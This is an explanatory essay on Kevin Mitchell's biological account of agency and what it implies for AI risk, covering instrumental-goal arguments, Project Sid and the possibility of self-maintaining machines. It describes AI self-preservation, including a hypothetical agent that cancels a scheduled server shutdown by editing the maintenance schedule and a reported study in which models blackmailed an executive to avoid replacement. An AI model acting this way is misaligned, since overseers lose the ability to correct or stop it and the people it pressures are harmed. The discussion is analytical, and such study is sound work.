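# Kevin Mitchell on machine agency and what it implies for AI risk

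## What Mitchell means by agency, and why language models lack it

Kevin Mitchell is a neurogeneticist at Trinity College Dublin. He studies the biology of agency and the nature of genetic and neural information, according to The Transmitter's profile *Kevin Mitchell*. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that evolution gave living things, and eventually people, real control over what they do.

Mitchell also thinks that large language models (LLMs) have no agency. LLMs are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict and produce language, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. If he is right, that seems to bear on the well-known worry that capable AI systems will pursue goals, gather power to reach them, and escape human control. Mitchell was mostly addressing other questions, such as whether bigger LLMs would amount to general intelligence, so any conclusion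 about risk is a further inference from his view of agency.

### From staying alive to having reasons

Publishers Weekly's review of *Free Agents* quotes Mitchell's definition of agency as the capacity of an organism to act with causal power in the world for its own reasons. Mitchell calls agency "the defining feature of life itself". The causal power belongs to the whole organism rather than to a molecule or circuit inside it. The phrase "its own reasons" is harder to explain, and Mitchell's explanation starts from thermodynamics.

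A bacterium must keep taking in energy and doing work, or its chemical reactions will run down to equilibrium with its surroundings and it will die. This continual work by which a living thing keeps itself in existence is called self-maintenance. Some of what happens to a bacterium helps it keep going and some does not, but nothing similar is true of a star. Mitchell told Mounk in *Kevin Mitchell on Free Will* that the sun and the universe have no purpose, but that a bacterium's purpose is to persist.

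Bacteria that swam towards sugar left more descendants than those that did not, so natural selection has left today's bacteria disposed to swim towards it. Potter and Mitchell (2022) argue in *Naturalising Agent Causation* that sugar therefore means something good to the bacterium, in the sense that the cell responds to the signal as it does because of what that response did for earlier cells. They distinguish the triggering cause of a movement (sugar reached a receptor) from its structuring causes (the history that linked the receptor to the motor), and they think an explanation that omits the history is incomplete. In their view, a system driven by such meanings is acting for reasons, though the reasons need not be conscious and mostly are not.

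Mitchell raised with Mounk the objection that a bacterium is only a tiny robot that its own proteins push around, and conceded that there is some truth in it. But he thinks laboratory experiments give a false picture, because they vary the sugar and hold everything else constant. Outside the laboratory, a bacterium meets sugar, toxins and crowding all at once, and has to balance them against its own metabolic state. He considers that enough for a very basic kind of agency, though he reserves the term "free will" for humans.

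### Eight criteria, a bacterium and a chatbot

Potter and Mitchell wrote the 2022 paper to defend agent causation, the idea that an agent as a whole can cause things. Opponents can attribute all the causation to the environment, to some part of the organism, or to particles. The paper lists eight criteria, and none of these objections would apply to a system that met them all. Its examples are living things. The chatbot column below applies the criteria to a case that Potter and Mitchell do not discuss, and some of the entries are debatable.

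| Criterion | A bacterium swimming towards food | A chatbot answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary, and work that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | A membrane separates inside from outside. Receptors carry a signal across it without letting the chemical in. | The model is a set of numbers that can run on many machines at once. Technicians and power stations keep the machines going. |
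| Persistence: the system lasts through time | The cell keeps replacing its atoms and, by constant work, preserves its organisation. | The stored numbers last as a rock lasts, because nothing disturbs them. |
| Endogenous activity: action that starts from within | The cell is always active, and food adjusts what it is already doing. | Computation starts when a question arrives and stops when the answer is complete. |
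| Holistic integration: parts that depend on one another | The cell's metabolic state changes its response to the same sugar. | The whole conversation affects each word of the answer, but the parts do not sustain one another. |
| Low-level indeterminacy: physics does not fix a single outcome | Molecules jitter about, and more than one thing could happen next. | The same physics applies, though engineers design chips to suppress the noise. Software can add randomness to the choice of words. |
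| Multiple realisability: a higher-level pattern does the causal work, whatever its fine detail | Many different arrangements of occupied receptors amount to the same signal. | Many slightly different voltages count as the same bit, and the same model runs on different chips. |
| Historicity: the past explains why the system responds as it does | Ancestors that swam towards food left more descendants. | Training adjusted the numbers to predict text, and then to give answers that people rated highly. |
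| Agent-level normativity: outcomes are good or bad for the whole system | Reaching the food helps the cell to survive. | A good answer helps the user. It is hard to say what it does for the chatbot. |

The chatbot meets the criteria of indeterminacy and multiple realisability about as easily as any computer does. It can reasonably be said to have a history and some integration, but it does badly on the other criteria. It is unclear how much this counts against its being an agent, because Potter and Mitchell call each criterion necessary but also say that the criteria come in degrees, so different systems have different "agency profiles".

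*Free Agents* as a whole does not rule out machine agents, although its definition of agency mentions only organisms and would exclude machines if taken literally. In an excerpt from the book, Mitchell (2023) suggests that machines may have to earn general intelligence "through the exercise of agency", as robots or as software entities that act in simulated environments. Potter and Mitchell write more explicitly that living things are not necessarily the only possible agents, and Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, describes agency as something an "entity" has when it controls its actions on the basis of its own purposes, goals or reasons. Showing that LLMs are not organisms is therefore not enough to show that they lack agency. The case against them rests mainly on persistence and agent-level normativity, because the chatbot does no work to stay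 in existence and nothing seems to be good or bad for it.

### The case against language models

Mitchell made his case in February 2025, in a conversation with Robert Yang for The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Yang's company had put LLM-driven characters into the video game Minecraft. In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) told Yang that scaling up LLMs would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He argued that LLMs are not alive or anchored in the world, are not doing anything, can't die, and have no goals. In the essay that accompanies the interview, he adds that an LLM has only a "world-of-words model", which captures what words mean in terms of other words, and that human readers connect those words to things.

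Mitchell's argument from self-maintenance links being alive, being able to die and having goals. Something that cannot die has no need to keep itself going, so nothing that happens is good or bad for it, and it has no goals of its own. Switching off the server does not kill a language model, because the same file can be loaded again unchanged.

Of Mitchell's complaints about LLMs, the one that they do nothing has become the hardest to defend. In early 2025 most people knew an LLM as a program that returned text. By November 2026 the philosopher Tom Cochrane, in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), listed hacking technology startups and solving famous open mathematical problems among the achievements of recent AI systems. Mitchell could still defend the claim as he does in *Could AI become conscious?* (2026), which suggests that one could regard a chatbot's "reasoning" as a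 bunch of happenings in some circuits, and not as anybody's act. But the claim is false if "doing" means having effects in the world, and if it means acting as an agent, the claim only repeats that LLMs lack agency and gives no extra reason to believe it.

Mitchell's claim about words concerns understanding. An LLM learns how "pickaxe" relates to "mine" and "shovel". In his account, the people who read the output supply the link between the word and the actual tool, which philosophers call grounding. Mitchell had been more cautious in the 2023 excerpt from *Free Agents*, where he wrote that such systems, if they understand anything, do not seem to understand it in the way humans do. His evidence was that questions about novel scenarios quickly confused them. That is no longer true in general, since an open mathematical problem is about as novel as a question gets.

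A system can have either understanding or agency without the other. A bacterium has agency, on Mitchell's view, but understands no words, while an LLM might understand everything it reads and still have no stake in it. Mitchell's essay describes how LLMs could gain the understanding they lack. Once an LLM controls a character in a virtual world, he writes, "pickaxe" refers to something the character can pick up. He treated autonomy as a separate matter, and asked Yang whether the characters were just carrying out their prompts or had real work of their own to do.

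The argument about risk depends on the claim about agency, because the worry is about what goals a system will pursue. Poor understanding would make a system less competent, or competent in odd ways. Researchers can measure that with performance tests, without settling what words mean to the system.

### AI agents and agents

The AI industry adds confusion by using "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. When asked to repair a faulty computer program, for example, such a system reads the files, runs the tests, and keeps editing and retesting until the tests pass or its budget runs out. It does better than a chatbot on endogenous activity, since each step triggers the next without anybody typing. But a system can fit the industry's definition even if nothing is good or bad for it, in which case it isn't an agent in Mitchell's sense.

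Cochrane thinks the label misleads people for much the same reason. He points out that a thermostat regulates temperature without having the goal of doing so. He accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he thinks these are meaningless apart from the aims people set, just as running past a defender is meaningless apart from trying to score. He argues, much as Mitchell does, that living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.

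The other kind can be called an assigned goal, meaning one that a system pursues because training, a designer or a user gave it that goal. In the repair example, the user assigns the goal of fixing the program. Training assigns vaguer goals, such as producing answers of a kind that human raters approved. Assigned goals can be unintended, since training can leave a system with a tendency that nobody chose, and Cochrane's talk of aims that humans set fits such cases less well. Mitchell's remark that LLMs have no goals makes most sense as a denial that they have goals of their own, since it would be strange to deny that the repair system is working towards passing tests.

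Many AI safety researchers worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This definition applies whether the system's goals are assigned or its own.

### Do reasons require self-maintenance?

Mitchell's argument depends on the premise that only something that has to keep itself going can have reasons of its own. The usual philosophical account of action does not include this premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* summarises it, that account explains intentional action by the mental states and events that cause it, so it requires mental states but not metabolism. Potter and Mitchell reject this approach, arguing that only an agent can have a belief or an intention in the first place. Their reply gives some reason to think that reasons must belong to an agent, but it does not yet show that the agent has to maintain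 itself.

Ordinary cases also cast doubt on the premise. A hunger striker acts for reasons, even though the strike threatens their survival. A chess program chooses moves by the standard of winning, which has no connection with its continued existence. If a standard that does nothing for survival can give the striker a reason to act, it is fair to ask why winning can't give the program one.

Potter and Mitchell's wording leaves it unclear whether an LLM's internal states could carry meaning. A bacterium maintains itself and was also shaped by natural selection, and they explain where meaning comes from mainly through selection. In their summary, they describe meaning as "attuned to given selection criteria" and give persistence and reproduction as the criteria in natural selection, which seems to leave room for others. Training an LLM is at least loosely a selection process, since it favours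 changes to the network that reduce its errors. An LLM would then have a history of selection without maintaining itself, and its internal states might carry meaning relative to predicting text or pleasing raters. Elsewhere in the paper they write of selection "that rewards persistence", which would probably rule this out. The two readings rarely give different answers for organisms, so they had little need to choose between them.

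The best answer in Mitchell's writings starts from cases like the hunger striker. He does not say that every reason serves survival. In a passage from the book, quoted in Goodreads' *Free Agents Quotes*, he writes that free will requires goals "further and further removed from the ultimate imperatives of survival". He told Mounk that animals build on some basic motivations that evolution gave them, and that people gain reasons through experience and reach new ones by reasoning. On this account, the hunger striker can care about a cause because the striker is already a creature to which things matter. The chess program has a standard but no basic motivations beneath it. If it loses, its programmer may be disappointed, but the program is no worse off.

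This is a plausible account of how living things came to have reasons. It is weaker as an account of what reasons require, because it doesn't rule out other ways of coming to have them. Mitchell could reply that a standard is a system's "own" only if failing to meet it leaves the system worse off. That position is coherent and fits how people usually talk about having a stake in an outcome. But it also makes the premise close to a decision about which reasons to call a system's own, and someone who accepts that decision can still expect the chess program to play to win.

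## Does a system need agency to be dangerous?

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), one of the earliest papers on the dangers of goal-directed AI, also starts with a chess program. In it, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, and argued that it would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other people's machines, and gather resources at others' expense. Omohundro reasoned that the robot would do this even without a built-in survival instinct, because it wins no games while it is off and can probably win more with more computing power.

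Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is something that a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals would be useful for almost any final goal, including staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, and acquiring resources. The standard argument goes roughly like this:

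1. Companies will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions for their effect on some outcome.
2. For most goals, a system does better if it keeps running, has more resources, and keeps the goal it has.
3. A capable enough system will work this out and act on it, unless something in its design or training prevents that.
4. So such systems may seek power and resist correction.

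Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what a task's overseers intended. The conclusion uses "may" because the third premise contains an exception, which much AI safety research tries to make true. Bostrom also argued against the hope that a clever enough system would drop a silly goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

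### Where the denial of agency matters

If LLMs lack agency in Mitchell's sense, they have no inborn drive to survive and no goals of their own, so there is no reason to expect them to start wanting to live or to turn on people out of resentment. That would rule out one story about how AI becomes dangerous, probably the most familiar one from films.

Bostrom, by contrast, wrote that a system that places no value on its survival for its own sake would still have an instrumental reason to survive in a fairly wide range of conditions. The first premise of this standard argument requires only a system that selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome, and an assigned goal is enough for that.

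Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight. The agent estimates that the job will take until 5 a.m., but the server it runs on will shut down for maintenance at 2 a.m. The agent's account has permission to edit the maintenance schedule. If it leaves the schedule alone, it has perhaps a 5% chance of finishing on time. If it cancels the shutdown, the chance rises to 95%. A system that ranks plans only by the chance of finishing will cancel the shutdown, even if it isn't alive and has no fear of death, because neither affects the ranking.

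The ranking would change if training or the instructions penalized interfering with the schedule by more than the 90 percentage points a plan gains from it. The agent would then leave the schedule alone or ask somebody. It would also have no reason to interfere if a second copy could take over the work at 2 a.m. Most animals, however, care whether they survive or are replaced. A rough way to tell an instrumental goal from a survival drive is therefore to see whether the system still protects itself when a replacement would do the job just as well.

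Mitchell's view does bear on how far instrumental goals extend. An organism needs to keep itself going for as long as it lives, whereas the database agent has no use for the server after 5 a.m. A system given only short jobs would have little reason to accumulate power over years. But people also assign open-ended goals, such as growing a business or keeping a network secure, and more resources may always be useful for those.

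Vague assignments can produce goals that nobody planned. Yang gave Mitchell a harmless example in their conversation for The Transmitter. In one run of the Minecraft simulation, torches appeared all over the ground, and Yang's team had to work out why. Some villagers seemed to be lost, and the mayor organised a search party. The mayor's son, who had recently converted to a religion of pasta, combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the lost villagers home. According to Yang, the team had only told the mayor to run the town and the pasta priest to spread his religion.

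Mitchell allows that goals might rest on something other than survival. In an interview about *Free Agents* on the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that an artificial agent may need a "master function" that gives it a reason to act one way rather than another, as staying alive does for organisms. When the host asked whether the system would have to maintain itself, Mitchell had an intuition that life is special in some way, but found it hard to articulate. He thought it an open question whether a system could build new goals and sub-goals on some other master function. If it could, it would have the structure that the standard argument assumes.

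### What Mitchell has said about AI fears

Mitchell does not seem to have said publicly whether he expects AI systems to escape human control. *Free Agents* comes close to the subject but does not address it. Alfonseca (2026), in *Natural and artificial intelligence*, quotes the end of the book's epilogue, where Mitchell writes that getting intelligence may require building "an intelligence" and that the next question will be whether we should do so.

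His most relevant remark is in a November 2026 blog post about a Nature article. In that article, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued that current AI systems are not conscious and that future ones probably won't be either. Mitchell notes that claims of conscious AI have prompted concerns about AI rights, personhood and autonomy, and other issues, some "even existential". He thinks the three are right to distrust the motives behind this talk, and he considers the ethical issues raised by AI as "a largely unregulated industry" much more real and pressing.

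The post is about consciousness and contains no verdict on whether fears of losing control are overblown. An unconscious system could still cancel a shutdown. The remark about regulation arguably gives more reason to worry about control, since weak regulation leaves companies to decide how much to test and oversee their own agents.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), whose view of LLMs is close to Mitchell's, conclude in *Transforming Agency* that an LLM is not an autonomous agent, partly because it is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". But they warn against taking much comfort from this view. They criticise the idea that most of the risk comes from hype and would fade if people understood that LLMs are statistical processors, because they think it disregards what the systems can really do.

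### Experimental evidence

Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems behave as the standard argument predicts. A well-known early test is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the main scenario, the instructions gave the model the goal of advancing American competitiveness. The model then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

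Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model tried to stop the replacement by threatening to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement, the models almost never misbehaved.

In another version, some models still resorted to blackmail even though, according to the emails, the replacement would share their goal. This resembles the database case with a second copy available, where an agent that values survival only as a means to its goal should not mind being replaced. So the standard argument probably doesn't explain the whole result, unless the models treated the emails as unreliable. Mitchell's theory gives no reason to expect a survival drive in an LLM either. My best guess is that imitation is part of the explanation. Human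 writing is full of people and robots who fight to stay alive, and a model that learns from it could reproduce the behaviour even though it has no metabolism to protect.

Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford and a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, has criticised this kind of research. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), he and his colleagues compare studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers read a great deal into striking anecdotes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to cues from the teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, and attributes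 wants and intentions to models without good evidence. Summerfield is still concerned about control, and the episode notes for The Nick Standlea Show's *Ex–Google DeepMind Scientist, "The Real AI Threat is Losing Control", Christopher Summerfield* (2025) give his view of the real risk of AI as losing control, not extinction.

The criticism only partly fits the blackmail study, which had control conditions and reported rates. But Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goal, and an affair that comes to light hours before a shutdown does look like the plot of a story, so the models may just have been continuing it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive,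 since a model's statements may be a poor guide to what produces its behaviour.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that such behaviour depends heavily on training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. This roughly fits the exception in the standard argument's third premise. However, training on cases that closely resembled the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a low rate of blackmail in one scenario doesn't guarantee a low rate in others.

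### Capability without agency

The standard argument is about very capable systems, so Mitchell's view would be more reassuring if systems needed agency to become very capable. He thought something like this in February 2025, when he wrote in The Transmitter that the prospects of LLMs becoming "real, autonomous AGI, purely by scaling up" were remote, partly because LLMs don't do anything.

Cochrane's list of what AI systems had achieved by November 2026 includes hacking technology startups and solving famous open mathematical problems. Mitchell could fairly reply that his forecast was about scaling alone, whereas developers have also trained LLMs by trial and error on tasks, given them tools, and run them in teams. He could add that the resulting systems are not autonomous in his sense. But even if he is right on both points, these systems can still hack startups.

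In *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence*, Mitchell argued that a system can't learn what causes what by watching passively. If Y always follows X, the way to find out whether X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. An AI agent repairing a program does this whenever it changes a line and reruns the tests. So acting on the world may well matter for intelligence, as Mitchell said, but recent AI systems apparently did not need a stake in their own survival.

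This makes it hard to take reassurance from Mitchell's view. If those systems have no agency, then a system can acquire very dangerous abilities without it. If acting and learning from the results has given them some agency, then we can't cite their lack of agency as a reason not to worry.

### Agency in kinds and degrees

It is less strange to say that AI agents have some agency if agency isn't all or nothing. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, describe it in terms of seven capacities:

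- representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to possible actions
- selecting and starting an action
- planning, and monitoring progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less without outside control, which they call autonomy

A system can have each capacity to a different degree, so no single score describes its agency. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and switch itself on when there is dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are limited agents.

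Chai and Railton's profiles of seven capacities resemble Potter and Mitchell's "agency profiles" but leave out self-maintenance. That omission may be a defect for understanding what makes an organism a self, but it seems like an advantage for judging danger, since the list covers what the standard argument relies on. A system needs goals and planning to arrive at an instrumental goal, and its autonomy affects whether anybody can step in before it acts.

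The capacities that create risk also make AI systems useful. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of these systems' goals, and the systems choose only sub-goals and plans. A driverless taxi would be no use to a passenger who had to specify every turn, and it has no time to consult anyone in the moment before a crash. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. Developers therefore have a standing incentive to hand over more control, whether or not anything can be good or bad for the system.

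*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, because this freedom could let them override human control. It favors semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. Under this approach, the company in the database example would ask whether the agent should have permission to edit the maintenance schedule, which it can decide without a theory of agency.

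## What if artificial agents were built on purpose?

A developer might want more than a useful tool and try to build a system that has a stake in what happens to it. Mitchell thinks this may be possible, and in the epilogue of *Free Agents* he offers some advice on how to do it. *Natural and artificial intelligence* reproduces the epilogue's closing paragraph, in which he describes evolution as a roadmap to intelligence. He doubts that an entity will appear if engineers just write algorithms. They may first have to build something with "the architecture of an entity" and then "let the algorithms emerge" as it learns from experience. As Kirkus Reviews noted, the book leaves open whether anyone should build such a system.

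Mitchell explained on the Brain Inspired podcast in October 2023 that each part of a living thing constrains the others in ways that hold the whole together, and that the parts keep regenerating those constraints. He thought that one could "probably build an artificial system" organised like this. Self-maintenance, as he describes it, is therefore a kind of organisation that doesn't require cells.

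### Whether the material matters

Mitchell takes a similar position in his November 2026 post about the Nature article by Seth, Block and Tononi. They called consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in today's kind of digital, silicon-based systems. Mitchell agrees that there is no good reason to think current systems are conscious, but he calls it a stretch to claim that conscious AI is impossible in principle.

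He accepts their first argument, that intelligence and consciousness are different, but points out that it has no bearing on what future systems could be like. Their second argument is against computational functionalism, the view that running the right algorithm is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it. They argue that what a brain does is inseparable from what it is made of.

Mitchell takes a position in between, which he calls non-computational functionalism. Neuroscientists can define many of the brain's operations abstractly, such as tracking which way an animal is heading or accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold for awareness. Different animals carry out the same operation with different circuits. This suggests that the material isn't everything, but it doesn't mean the brain strings together small logical steps like a digital chip. On Mitchell's view, functional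 organisation is what matters, so a machine could be conscious, but it doesn't follow that any particular program would be.

In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel breaks arguments like Seth's into two steps: ordinary AI systems lack some biological property, and consciousness requires that property. Seth proposes autopoiesis, in which a system continuously regenerates its own material components. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests metabolism, in a sense that involves the spontaneous motion of molecules, so a solar-powered robot wouldn't have it. Schwitzgebel thinks Godfrey-Smith gives little positive argument for the second step, and Mitchell makes much the same complaint about Seth and Block.

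Mitchell's post is about consciousness, and extending it to agency is an inference. But his own case against LLMs has the same two steps, with self-maintenance as the missing property and goals in place of consciousness. A critic could fairly ask him for the evidence he asks of Seth. His best reply is probably that self-maintenance is a kind of functional organisation, so he can require it without requiring biology. If so, engineers could in principle build an agent in his sense. It would remain unclear whether a program on an ordinary computer could be one, or whether the machine would need a body that it maintains.

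### Project Sid

Project Sid, in which Yang's company, Altera, released 1,000 artificial characters into Minecraft, may be the hardest existing case for Mitchell's criteria. Yang told The Transmitter that he has been trying to build "digital humans" since he was 17, and that he means the term literally, including emotion, desire and consciousness.

Each character runs on a set of modules. One infers what other characters want. Another predicts an action's result and compares the prediction with what happens. A filter passes only the important information to a top-level module, the cognitive controller, which makes the larger decisions. Many of the modules are LLMs with different instructions, and they send each other messages in ordinary language.

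With this design, a character would agree to do something and then not do it, because one module chose the words and another chose the action. Yang's team changed the design so that the character first forms an intention, which then drives both speech and action.

The team also wanted the characters to stay active when nobody was telling them what to do, so it gave them boredom:

1. The program stores a number for each character, and the number rises with time.
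2. When something happens, an LLM judges whether it was interesting. If it was, the number falls.
3. If the number reaches a threshold, which Yang's team sets, the controller receives the message "You feel bored."
4. The controller can then choose something new for the character to do.

By Mitchell's criteria of agency, the character does better than a chatbot. It starts new activities without a prompt from a user, and its internal state changes how it responds to the same surroundings. The goal could still be the character's own even though Yang's team chose the threshold, since animals don't choose the point at which they get hungry either, which was set by natural selection.

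A better objection is that a character would be no worse off if its boredom stayed at the maximum forever, whereas an animal that ignores its hunger starves. The exception would be if the character really suffered from boredom, but Yang did not claim that the characters are conscious. So relieving boredom is probably an assigned goal.

Food is a harder case. Mitchell pointed out to Yang that the characters are mortal in a sense, since they die if they don't get enough virtual food. A character that looks for food is therefore working to stay in existence, at least inside the game. But this does nothing to maintain the program or the computer, and Yang noted that a dead character can be resurrected. Whether looking for food counts as self-maintenance seems to depend on whether the agent is the character or the software behind it, which the interview did not settle.

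Project Sid also departs from the epilogue's advice. In his essay for The Transmitter, Mitchell describes a slow route to general intelligence, starting with simple agents that cope with some environment and gradually making them more complex. He writes that Yang's team bypassed this by connecting a control system to ChatGPT. The characters get their common sense from human writing, and Yang's team prompts them to be sociable. At one point the characters voted to change their constitution and then obeyed the new version. Yang explained this partly by the common-sense idea, supplied by the LLM, that one should follow the law. The behaviour is impressive, but it isn't much evidence that the characters had needs that the new constitution served.

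Mitchell nevertheless told Yang that he had been "blown away" by the talk and that Yang seemed to be building "artificial life forms or things that are agents". He praised the design as far more biologically grounded than "naive AGI ideas". He was much warmer about it than about LLMs, though he did not go through his criteria and conclude that the characters meet them.

### Growing autonomy and the fear of death

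Near the end of the interview, Mitchell raised a science-fiction scenario in which developers keep making such characters more complicated, more human-like and presumably more autonomous. He then asked about the characters' welfare, whereas a safety researcher would probably have asked whether people could still control them. He asked whether Yang worried about creating virtual persons who deserve concern, and whether Yang was building moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake.

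Yang expected this to become a very important problem sooner or later. He thought it was not a big deal yet, because the characters don't fear or contemplate death and players have not become very attached to them. When Mitchell asked whether the agents themselves would be unhappy to be taken away, Yang said developers can control that more easily, by giving agents every other human quality but leaving out the fear of death.

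An agent built without a fear of death may still have a drive to persist. A bacterium presumably has no such fear, yet on Mitchell's account everything it does is organised around staying alive. To remove that drive, a developer would have to remove the self-maintenance too, and then Mitchell's theory gives no clear reason to call the result an agent, unless some other master function can take the place of self-maintenance.

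Mitchell also asked whether the characters' behaviour is deterministic. An LLM's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Yang explained that with the temperature at zero and the same starting conditions, two runs of the simulation come out almost identical. His team can watch the first run, then enter the second and ask a character what it is about to do. The character may answer wrongly, because the LLM that answers can't predict the character's behaviour well enough.

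This matters for control because one easy way to supervise an autonomous system is to ask it about its plans. Yang's example suggests that the answer could be wrong even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Rerunning the simulation gives a better prediction, but nobody can do that with a system that acts in the real world.

### How self-maintenance could add danger

The database agent would protect itself only in order to finish its task. A system that really maintained itself might protect itself for a further reason. Mitchell has not made this argument, but some of its steps are his:

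1. A self-maintaining system needs energy and repair, and it stops existing without them. Mitchell holds this about living things, and thinks that someone could probably build an artificial system with the same kind of organisation.
2. These needs give the system goals of its own. Mitchell holds this about organisms, and would presumably say the same of a machine that was organised in the same way.
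3. The system's needs can conflict with its instructions. This follows fairly easily from the first two steps, but Mitchell doesn't seem to have drawn the conclusion.
4. The system's makers cannot fully set its goals. Mitchell's advice to let the algorithms emerge suggests this, although he offers it as a route to intelligence and not as a warning.
5. If the system is capable enough, it may escape human control. The historian Michael Bess, in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, argues for this step. Mitchell has not endorsed it.

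Bess calls his version the paradox of autonomous intelligent agency. People would design every such entity, yet each could break completely free of human control. But besides maintaining themselves, his entities are sentient, self-aware and intelligent, and in his scenario one of them redesigns itself in cycles of a few hours. Most of the danger in that scenario seems to come from the intelligence and the self-redesign, and a system with only assigned goals might have both.

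If a robot's only goal is to keep the pumps running in a flooded mine, it has no reason to object when a supervisor replaces it with a better one. A self-maintaining robot would have a reason to object however well the new one pumped, because all its other goals rest on its own continued existence.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Yang seems fairly confident that developers can pick which human qualities an agent gets. That may be true of a boredom threshold, which is a single number, but it is harder to believe of goals that a system learns over years of looking after itself. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that the AI community's dominant vision of general intelligence needs to change, and that expectations about safety should draw more on the intelligence of animals and humans. Nobody fully sets the goals of a horse or a guard dog, but people manage them tolerably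 well with training and fences. The comparison is encouraging only if the agents are less intelligent than the people managing them.

Self-maintenance could also make a system safer in some ways. Biological needs tend to have a limit. An animal that has eaten enough stops looking for food, and a robot with a full battery and sound parts might likewise seek nothing more for a while. A system assigned to grow a business has no such stopping point. People would also have some leverage over a machine that depends on them for electricity and spare parts, though that dependence would give the machine a reason to find its own supply.

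Self-maintenance might also make copying harder. An LLM can spread to other machines as a file, but an agent couldn't if being an agent requires a particular body that keeps rebuilding itself. It would die with that body, as an animal does, so people could stop it by stopping the body.

Self-maintenance alone isn't much of a threat, since bacteria maintain themselves and people can remove them by washing their hands. The worst case is probably a system that combines an LLM's knowledge and speed with lasting needs of its own. Project Sid is far from that, but it shows that a developer can attach an LLM to a control system without waiting for anything to evolve.

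### Whether anyone should build them

The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) thinks the question is mostly idle because true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge in artificial systems. He gives three reasons. Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while someone else supplies an algorithm's target. Organisms have no division between software and hardware, while computers keep the two as separate as possible. And organisms live in a "large world" where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms work in a small one where every problem is well-defined. Jaeger returned to the differences between organisms and artificial agents in a podcast conversation, *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (Middlebrooks and Jaeger, 2026).

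Jaeger is more pessimistic about artificial agency than Mitchell, although they agree on a lot about organisms. Jaeger's third reason has held up least well. Cochrane's list of AI achievements includes proving a theorem, which is a well-defined problem, but also hacking a startup, which is a much messier one.

Jaeger concludes that discussion of how to develop and deploy AI should focus on the dangers and opportunities of current narrow AI. This doesn't follow even if he is right about agency. An AI agent that can work for hours across many kinds of task is neither narrow in the usual sense nor a true agent in Jaeger's sense. Some of the most serious risks may come from such systems, and people who consider only narrow tools and true agents would tend to miss those risks.

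Yang, by contrast, wants to build human-like agents partly for safety. He thinks people will find it hard to work with very powerful machines that lack fundamental human qualities. His main example is emotion. Nobody has full conscious control over emotional expression, so people are better at spotting fake smiles or fake crying than at producing them. Emotional expression therefore reveals what someone really wants, and others can use it to decide whether to trust them.

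This argument depends on the expression being hard to fake. A program can display tears whenever doing so is useful to its developer or to the program itself. Yang's point would apply only to a machine built so that its real motives determined its expressions and it could not override them. Making a character's speech and action depend on the same intention is a small step in that direction. It helps the character keep its promises, but it wouldn't prevent it from intending to deceive.

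In a Big Think interview, the philosopher Jonny Thomson asked Seth whether things become dangerous once an AI has a will to survive. Seth replied that no one should really be trying to build a conscious AI, and asked why anyone would, apart from a desire to play God. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) extends the warning to systems that only seem conscious. But a will to survive may not require consciousness. If Mitchell is right about bacteria, something can work to keep itself going without any experience, and a ban on conscious AI would not necessarily cover a machine like that.

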